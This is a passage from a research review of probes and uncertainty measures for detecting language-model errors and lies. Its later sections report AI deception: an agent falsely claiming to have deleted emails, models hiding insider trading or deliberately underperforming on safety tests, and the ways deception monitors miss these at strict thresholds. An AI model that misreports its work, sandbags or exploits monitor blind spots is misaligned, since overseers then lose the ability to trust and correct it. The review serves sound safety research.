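A model can also have the right fact and still give a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues found that in 36% to 80% of each model's errors on the scientist questions, the model had correctly answered both separate questions about the relevant facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the figure was 61%. No model had answered both questions incorrectly in more than 5.5% of its errors. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell from 37% to 3.4%.

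*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model in this position is uncertain between two answers, which an uncertainty estimate could detect. The study asked a model each question six times, once taking the most likely tokens and five times sampling with a little randomness. It counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six responses were exactly right.

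They then asked the same question after a different introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob needs only half marks to pass a test. If the model's most likely answer was now wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each.

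Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. For Mistral-7B with the child's introduction, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Errors from a 27-billion-parameter model had at least as high a certainty as errors from a 9-billion-parameter model in the same family.

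The certain errors also tended to recur when the introduction changed. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of errors that appeared under both introductions by the number that appeared under either. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the overlap was 28% for errors with a high first-token probability and 5% for random sets of errors of the same size, so the certain errors are not just measurement noise. Their recurrence doesn't establish a separate cause, however, because some questions may produce high probabilities whatever the introduction.

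Simhi and colleagues next tried having the model decline to answer when its uncertainty, measured in several ways, was high. Every measure let through a substantial share of the errors, and agreement among sampled answers let through the most. This is partly a matter of definition, since an error made with high certainty will usually pass a test of certainty, but the finding that none of the measures they tried solved the problem is more informative.

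In Bob's test, the model might give a weak student's answers because it is continuing a text about one, in which case its errors would be weak evidence about ordinary use. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with more natural prompts, including some that asked only for accurate and truthful answers. Even those turned 4% to 12% of reliably correct answers into errors, depending on the model and the questions. Llama-3.1-8B normally answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but it answered the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

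*HACK* sorts errors by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain of its output. Among errors on known answers, 9% to 43% were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. These errors were still much rarer than those caused by missing or wrong knowledge. Of every 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google, Mistral got about 640 wrong on all six tries and about 310 right on all six. At the rates in *HACK*, a realistic prompt would turn about 28 of those 310 answers into errors, and the model would be certain of about 11 of them, judging by the first token. Such errors should make up a larger share of the total as models learn more facts. The scientist questions suggest that this has happened, although Hu and colleagues designed them to provoke this kind of error.

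Simhi and colleagues tested their sorting of the errors by pushing the models' activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for correct ones. They reasoned that this could correct an error only if the model already knew the answer. On TriviaQA, the intervention corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers and 5% to 7% of the rest. The difference supports the sorting, but the intervention left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

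Probes did somewhat better than uncertainty estimates on the high-certainty errors. Simhi and colleagues used each method to decide when a model should abstain. Linear probes on a middle layer prevented the most of these errors, followed by uncertainty estimates and then prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer. Training a probe with extra examples of high-certainty errors helped further, but its advantage over existing methods was only 1 to 5 percentage points. The probes worked nearly as well on types of prompt that were not in their training data. The activations therefore seem to contain some sign of these errors that the output probabilities lack, although the modest scores of hidden-state methods on the scientist questions suggest that this sign isn't always strong.

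### What rewording the question reveals

Semantic entropy compares samples that differ only in their random seed. For their sorting, Kim and colleagues also used up to 30 rewordings of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. What they call "confabulations" are nearly the opposite of the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues had already given that name. "Persistent errors" is a clearer term for them, and "vanishing errors" is clearer for the semantic illusions.

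With ten rewordings, 62% of errors vanished, meaning that at least one variation brought out the right answer. Another 36% persisted, and in the remaining 2% the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that invited the model to admit when it didn't know. The table gives the shares before and after, along with the percentage of each type that seven detectors based on uncertainty missed on average:

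| Type of error | Share, no invitation | Missed | Share, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Model expresses doubt | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

When invited to express doubt, the model did so for most of its persistent errors. This suggests that it usually lacked the fact instead of holding a wrong one, though the invitation may also have produced some doubt that the model would not otherwise have shown. The few errors that still persisted are more likely to reflect wrong facts, and the detectors missed half of them. Individual detectors varied widely around these averages.

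Vanishing errors were much easier to correct than persistent ones. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods fixed about 30% of the vanishing errors they flagged and tried to correct, and 4% of the persistent ones. This fits the idea that the model has access to the right answer when it makes a vanishing error but not when it makes a persistent one.

One right answer in ten attempts can also be luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and its error would then count as vanishing. For the median vanishing error, only 17% of rewordings produced a right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama. Kim and colleagues showed that the rewordings did not give the answer away, but this doesn't rule out guessing. The 62% therefore probably overestimates how often the model had the fact.

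A detector could compute semantic entropy over answers to different wordings of a question, instead of over repeated answers to the same wording. It might then catch a model that confidently answers "Arctic fox" to one wording and "polar bear" to the others. But it would also have to tolerate some disagreement when the model's usual answer is right. If each rewording independently changed a correct answer 5% of the time, ten rewordings would produce at least one different answer in about 40% of cases. In practice, the changes cluster on particular questions, so fewer correct answers should be affected. The detector would still miss a wrong answer that the model repeats under every wording, because the entropy would be zero.

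## Wrong steps in arithmetic and reasoning

A model may never have learned the fact it needs to give someone's birthplace, but a question that asks it to add 14 and 7 supplies the numbers. If the model gets such a step wrong, its activations may still contain signs of the right answer or of an error in the calculation. The evidence that errors leave readable traces is stronger for these steps than for false associations about well-known people.

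### Drawing a graph of one step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in the steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes out as it solves a problem. They first replaced each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP's output using at most 128 of its own 131,072 features on any token.

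They then drew an attribution graph for each step, the kind of map that Anthropic's researchers had used to trace refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. In the usual method, an arrow's weight is the first node's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second.

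Take the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model has written 5 + 9 = 14 and should now add 7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the multiplication sign activates one feature and the plus sign another:

| Feature | Activation | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 4 | 0.5 to "Multiply" | 2.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 0.7 to "Add" | 1.4 |

"Multiply" gets the higher score, so the model writes the wrong step. If the multiplication feature had an activation of 1.5, it would contribute only 0.75 and the model would correctly write "Add". The two graphs have the same nodes and arrows but different weights.

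Real graphs can contain thousands of features, so Zhao and colleagues kept only the parts that accounted for most of the influence on the output. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their average and highest activations, their spread across layers, the density of the arrows and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They then trained a classifier built from many small decision trees to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

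### How well the graphs reveal errors

The steps came from logical expressions made of "True" and "False", from arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A larger model labelled every step. For the first two sources, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a program agreed with it. They also dropped everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a correct calculation on a wrong number is hard to label. Errors made up 0.2% of the logic steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the word-problem steps. The AUROCs were:

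| Detector | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph statistics | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best score from output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best score from activations | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The graphs performed best in every comparison, but even a score of 0.92 would leave a monitor with many false alarms. To catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier had to flag 37% of correct ones. In 10,000 steps, about 120 of them wrong, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also far too slow for routine monitoring, and offer it as a scientific instrument.

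The comparison probably overstates how much the graphs add to ordinary activations. The linear probes read an average over all the tokens in a step, which may blur a signal that appears at one token. On the logic and word problems, the probes worked best on the token embeddings, which come before any computation, so they were probably detecting the step's wording. In other experiments, probes have done much better on arithmetic.

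Feature strength also mattered more than the shape of the graph. Leaving out the statistics on activations and influence lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, while leaving out those on the pattern of connections lowered it only to 0.91. One would expect this if errors and correct steps used much the same components at different strengths.

When Zhao and colleagues projected the statistics for word problems into two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones, and some correct steps lay in a separate region. An anomaly score would do badly on such data because many wrong steps would look more typical than the correct steps at the edges. The classifier succeeded because it was trained on labelled errors.

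What it learned carried over poorly from one kind of task to another:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Two of the scores are below chance. A single classifier could learn all three tasks, but only from examples of errors in each. Anyone using this method on a new kind of problem would therefore need to collect and label errors on it first.

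### Two corrected errors

In one failure, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 + 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98, added 7 and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues reran the step with that feature set to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

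In their other example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, then misread the minus sign and computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model computed −1 × 41 = −41.

The paper reports only these two cases, and it gives no success rate for such changes or any measure of how often they spoil correct steps. In the first case, setting the feature to zero may have done little more than make "Multiply" less likely, because a last-layer feature acts directly on the choice of the next word. Once the model had written "Add", the rest was easy. The experiment shows that the feature helped to cause the error, which a probe's accuracy can't show, but it doesn't explain why the feature was too active.

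### Right answers that the model does not use

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler failure they call procedural hallucination, in which a model reports the wrong value even though the right one is in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and asks for KEY1. When the model errs, it sometimes gives none of the roughly 50 candidate words, but more often it gives the wrong candidate.

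With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe trained on the trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate identified the right one 73.9% of the time at the final layer and 8.3% at a middle layer. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, where the prompt changes the value of one key several times and asks for the first value, final-layer accuracy was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

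Information can be present and unused because the output depends on only some of what the activations contain. Karim and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If V is the right value, H the final activations and Y the model's choice, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H)

since the model computes Y from H. The right side is the information available and the left side is the information used. If H contains strong evidence for "apple" and slightly stronger evidence for "banana", the model says "banana", and a probe that has learned where to look can still find "apple". Experiments that copied activations between successful and failed runs suggested that late attention layers tend to bring in the right value and late MLPs tend to override it. Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400,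 even with 1,024 tokens of filler.

As with the quirky models, a detector could raise an alarm whenever the probe and the model disagree, without knowing the right answer. In the best setting, this would catch at least 74% of the model's wrong answers. But it would also raise a false alarm whenever the probe was wrong and the model was right. If the probe were also right 74% of the time when the model was right, then among 1,000 answers with 50 errors, the detector would catch at least 37 errors and raise about 250 false alarms. The method is useful only if the probe is rarely wrong when the model is right.

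Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built a detector for errors in three-digit addition. They read the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, just before the model answers. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time on a dataset in which half the model's answers were wrong. Flagging cases where two such probes disagreed identified errors with about 90% accuracy.

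The model seems to arrange the digits around a circle, so a probe that measured an angle succeeded where one that treated the digit as increasing along a single direction failed. Detectors trained on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on additions within word problems. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps that one detector had flagged, it corrected up to 11.8% of the real errors.

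A probe might do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where probes could already recover the two numbers but could not predict the sum, so the probes were probably not simply adding. They cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the answer.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests why a model might fail to use what it has computed. It reports that models do most of their arithmetic in higher layers but check results in lower and middle ones, before the answer is fully encoded. Adding activations from higher layers to lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

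In other errors, the model's internal state doesn't contain the right answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined a small model trained on synthetic maths problems. Many of its mistakes occurred because its internal state marked a quantity as ready to calculate when it wasn't. Probes could reveal some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step, but only to someone who knew which quantities were ready. A detector that compared the model's internal state with its output would find that they agreed.

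### One rule, easy and hard sums

As with the Obama sentences, a readable difference between the internal states behind right and wrong answers doesn't imply separate mechanisms. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes a single rule that explains both right and wrong sums. Models that write numbers one digit at a time start from the left, so they must predict whether a carry will arrive from the right. According to the paper, they look only one digit ahead.

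For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so a carry is certain and the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the last digits. The rule doesn't use the last digits, so it can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did poorly on sums of this second kind. While the models were producing the first digit, probes could recover the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, so the models had little information for determining the carry.

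Baeumel and colleagues predict that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, assuming that the 19 possible totals of two digits are equally likely. But ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so about 95% is a better estimate for random numbers. The models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, which suggests that they sometimes do slightly better than the rule.

This offers another explanation for the success of Sun and colleagues' detector. They report that most of Gemma 2 2B's errors affect the first digit, as we would expect if the model used the rule. If the model followed the rule exactly, all these errors would be on sums whose middle digits add up to 9, but only about 5% of its correct answers would be. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a detector could then reach 97% accuracy just by flagging those sums. It would flag 147 + 255 whether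 the model was about to answer 302 or the correct 402.

A flexible probe could even output the true digit without reading it from the activations. In the balanced dataset, nearly every sum of this kind would be an error, so the probe could pick whichever of the two possible digits the model was not about to write. The check at layer 5 doesn't rule this out, because the digit the model will write also becomes readable only in later layers. A test restricted to sums whose middle digits add up to 9, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, would show whether the activations contain the true answer or only a sign of difficulty.

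Recognising difficulty would still be useful. On random sums, this detector would flag one answer in ten and catch every error of this type, and half of the flagged answers would be wrong. A monitor can therefore work even when right and wrong answers share a mechanism, if the mechanism fails on a recognisable set of inputs.

Studies of individual neurons also suggest that correct and incorrect answers come from shared components. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that Llama3-8B adds and subtracts with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result within some range. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less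 support in total. The same neurons seemed to produce the errors, by giving a wrong answer slightly more support than the right one.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified neurons that the models used in all three formats, then found calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

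They conclude that the failures came from different activation states of a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. This is plausible, but the copied activations come from late layers and may already contain the answer. Copying them could correct the output even if the failure began earlier, for example when the model misread a number in a word problem. The experiment shows that the same late neurons can produce the right answer in each format, but it doesn't locate the original mistake.

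### Longer solutions and reasoning models

These experiments mostly concern single steps by models with a few billion parameters. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a whole solution to a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. The AUROC on new problems was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for long reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B, activations from the first step alone gave 0.79. The model's stated confidence was barely lower for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) than for correct ones (4.87).

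Much of this signal may come from the difficulty of the problem, so Yuan and colleagues compared several attempts at the same problem. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts got higher error scores than correct ones, though only slightly in one model. In the reasoning model they did not, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. The probe was poor at choosing among attempts. With 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, choosing the solution with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88% of problems, so a probe that ranked attempts at the same problem well should have done much better.

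*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once question difficulty was accounted for, but they did separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing activations. Pushing activations away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and blending in activations from correct solutions often made the output incoherent. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. The two corrections by Zhao and colleagues don't contradict this, because each changed a single feature that a person had chosen for a particular mistake rather than a general error direction.

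*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) separates right from wrong solutions without labelled errors by measuring how activations change across tokens and layers. The pattern is clear in reasoning models but weaker on questions that depend heavily on knowledge, which is consistent with errors of recall being hard to detect.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They took failed solutions to hard maths problems from two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters. To find when each solution became hopeless, they restarted it from many points and sampled several continuations from each. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. Some solutions could still have succeeded at every point tested. Others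 were recoverable until a particular step, after which almost no continuation reached the right answer.

A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than a classifier that used only features of the text. But with the larger model, the probe put the chance of success at 50% or more for 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable. This may be because a model that doesn't detect its mistake continues normally from the wrong result, so the rest of the solution looks sound.

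A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, was less confident about the ruined solutions than about the recoverable ones. The activations therefore contain some information about the type of failure, but a probe trained only on final answers doesn't learn to use it. Finding the fatal step was harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe specifically for this on the smaller model, but in ten runs it never beat a rule that picked a late step based on the solution's length.

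## Lies told on instruction

When a model makes a mistake in a sum or a proof, the right answer may be nowhere in its activations. A lie should be easier to detect, because the model's output contradicts what it represents internally. If someone tells a model to answer every yes-or-no question falsely and it succeeds, it must be working out the true answer and reversing it, since guessing would make about half its answers true, so its activations must contain the true answer at some point.

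A model told to lie can give a false answer to an open question without recalling the true one. Asked for the capital of France, it could name a random city and would almost always say something false. The instruction to lie also changes the activations in its own way, so a probe can score well on its training data by detecting the instruction, whether or not the model goes on to lie.

### Probes for truth

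The first probes of this kind were built to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues searched, without labels, for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. In 2023 the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and that Burns's method had similar trouble. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned to detect the association between Paris and France, which is also present in "Paris is not in France".

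In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built simple datasets to separate truth from plausibility. For statements that a city is in a certain country, the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated with its truth at 0.85. When "not" was inserted, the correlation was −0.63. A probe for plausible text would therefore do well on the first set and badly on the second. Their probes trained on likely and unlikely text did perform worse than chance on data where truth and likelihood diverged.

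Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalized better to new topics, especially in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the information such a probe detects. They took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities and added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-70B, this moved the model's output 81% of the way from its usual value for false statements to its usual value for true ones. Subtracting the difference from the activations of true statements moved the output 95% of the way in the other direction. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's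 accuracy alone, but the statements were so uncontroversial that the difference might represent "commonly believed" rather than "true".

### Honest and dishonest instructions

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The designer puts the same factual statement into the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The designer then trains a linear probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations on the reply. The probe ignores the last five tokens, so its input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. Since the words are the same in both cases, only the effect of the instruction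 differs.

The probe carried over well to quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on such tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to replicate that second figure. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the institute could reproduce it only by following the released code where it appears to differ from the published method. The method gives each reply the average score of its tokens and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens of all the harmless replies and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their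 individual scores. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Pooling can set the threshold too low if short replies tend to score high. In an invented example, 95 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, and their token scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five other harmless replies have five tokens each, and every token scores 3. These short replies supply only 25 of the 9,525 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled scores is about 2.4. All five short replies average 3 and exceed that threshold, so the false-positive rate is 5% instead of the intended 1%.

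The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a high AUROC is weak evidence of good detection at a strict threshold, as it was for Gao's monitors for planted instructions. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

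Something close to this happened when Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Nobody told these agents to lie, but various pressures, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a broken tool, gave them reasons to misreport what they had done. One agent used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the emails in question. A probe for false claims of this sort had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 task transcripts, 37 of which contained one:

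| False-positive rate per harmless turn | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

At the strictest setting, the probe caught 7 of 37 cases, or 19%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. That is far below the roughly 71% that an AUROC of 0.979 would have meant if the scores had followed normal curves with equal spread.

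The false-positive rates are per turn, and a task takes 16 turns on average, so the share of honest tasks with at least one false alarm may be higher. At the strictest setting, that share can't exceed about 2.6%, because a detector that missed 81% of deceptive tasks and flagged more honest ones than that could not reach an AUROC of 0.979. There is no such limit at the 5% setting, where the detector catches every deceptive task but may also flag many honest ones. The activations came from a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so they show how one model represents another's false claims, not the internal state of the model that made them.

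### Lies by more capable models

Most early tests of lie detectors used models that are weak by current standards. To see whether detection gets harder as models improve, Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that induce lying through direct instruction, pressure or role-play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

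They tried four detectors. The first is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The second is a new probe that reads the model's activations at its "yes" or "no" answer when asked afterwards whether it lied. The third is a classifier that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The fourth is a second language model that reads the transcript and the written reasoning.

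All four detectors detected lies better in more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. With the Goldowsky-Dill probe, balanced accuracy was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.95 for the much more capable GLM-4.7. The trend is loose, however, and the highest-ranked model in the test, Kimi K2.6, scored only the median, 0.84.

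If 1% of honest answers set off an alarm, as the designers intended, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 would mean catching 69% of lies, and 0.95 would mean catching 91%. Cooney and colleagues regard the trend as some evidence that representations of honesty become more accessible as models improve. It might also arise because stronger models more consistently lie when told to, which would make the labels more accurate. The trend covers only prompted lies, and the same probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training.

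### One probe for every kind of lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method leaves several choices open, and Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which ones matter. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer, 2.5% for the choice of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%.

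They then tested the probe with its standard instructions on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, when the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood, to 0.374, when it was pressured to lie about facts it had. In one of the pressure tests, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat a truthful answer as deceptive when it doesn't fit the role. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

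Instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, gave better probes for some of these tests. The average AUROC over the ten sets was as follows:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative | 0.721 |
| Best instructions for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked it using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent, and that developers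 should decide which kind worries them before choosing a probe. But the importance of the instructions could also mean that each probe detects the effects of a particular wording.

Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the low scores elsewhere do not mean that honest and deceptive replies look alike inside the model. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap on scenarios from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. They asked Mistral Small 3.1 whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and read the activations there. One probe had learned from other lies and another from examples of the lie in question:

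| Lie | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on this lie |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| A wrong answer to a question on hazardous science | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| A denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column may overstate what a probe can learn about lying. For example, every lie in the last row is a denial, so a probe could succeed by recognising denials. A probe that could combine pairs of features did no better in general than a linear one.

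*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why a probe that works on one kind of lie fails on another. Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play lies and tested them on other kinds. On reports that hide insider trading, the AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.936 for a probe trained on those reports. On deliberate underperformance, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.606 and 0.869.

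They then restricted the probe to about 14 of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Trained on the same role-play lies, it now reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. The original probe's inputs had therefore contained usable information, but it had put its weight on the wrong directions. Picking the right ones required labelled examples of the new lies, which a designer may not have. When a language model picked them from descriptions of what each direction seemed to represent, the AUROC was 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on underperformance.

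### A game with allies and rivals

An AUROC of 0.12 or 0.374 is worse than guessing, and it is tempting to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a simple game to show why that doesn't follow. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the plainest version, it replies with the digit itself:

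| User | True value | Prescribed answer | Output symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a designer wants a truth probe and trains it on conversations with allies, where the model is known to behave honestly. In those rows the last three columns are identical, so labelling the examples by truth, by prescribed answer or by output symbol gives the same list of zeros and ones. The fitting procedure therefore returns the same probe in each case, and nothing in the training data makes it a probe for truth rather than for the prescribed answer or the output symbol.

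With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. An AUROC near zero for the truth therefore means a nearly perfect one for the prescribed answer.

The main experiments removed the output symbol from this tangle by drawing a new code for every conversation, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Truth and prescribed answer still coincided for allies, so a second set of probes learned from allies and rivals together, with the true value as the label. Both sets faced the same new conversations with rivals:

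| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards during training | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

If the truth had disappeared, the probes trained on allies should have scored about 0.5. A score of 0.006 means the probe separated the two values almost perfectly but got them the wrong way round. Reversing it would give 0.994, but a designer who had only honest examples could not know that it needed reversing.

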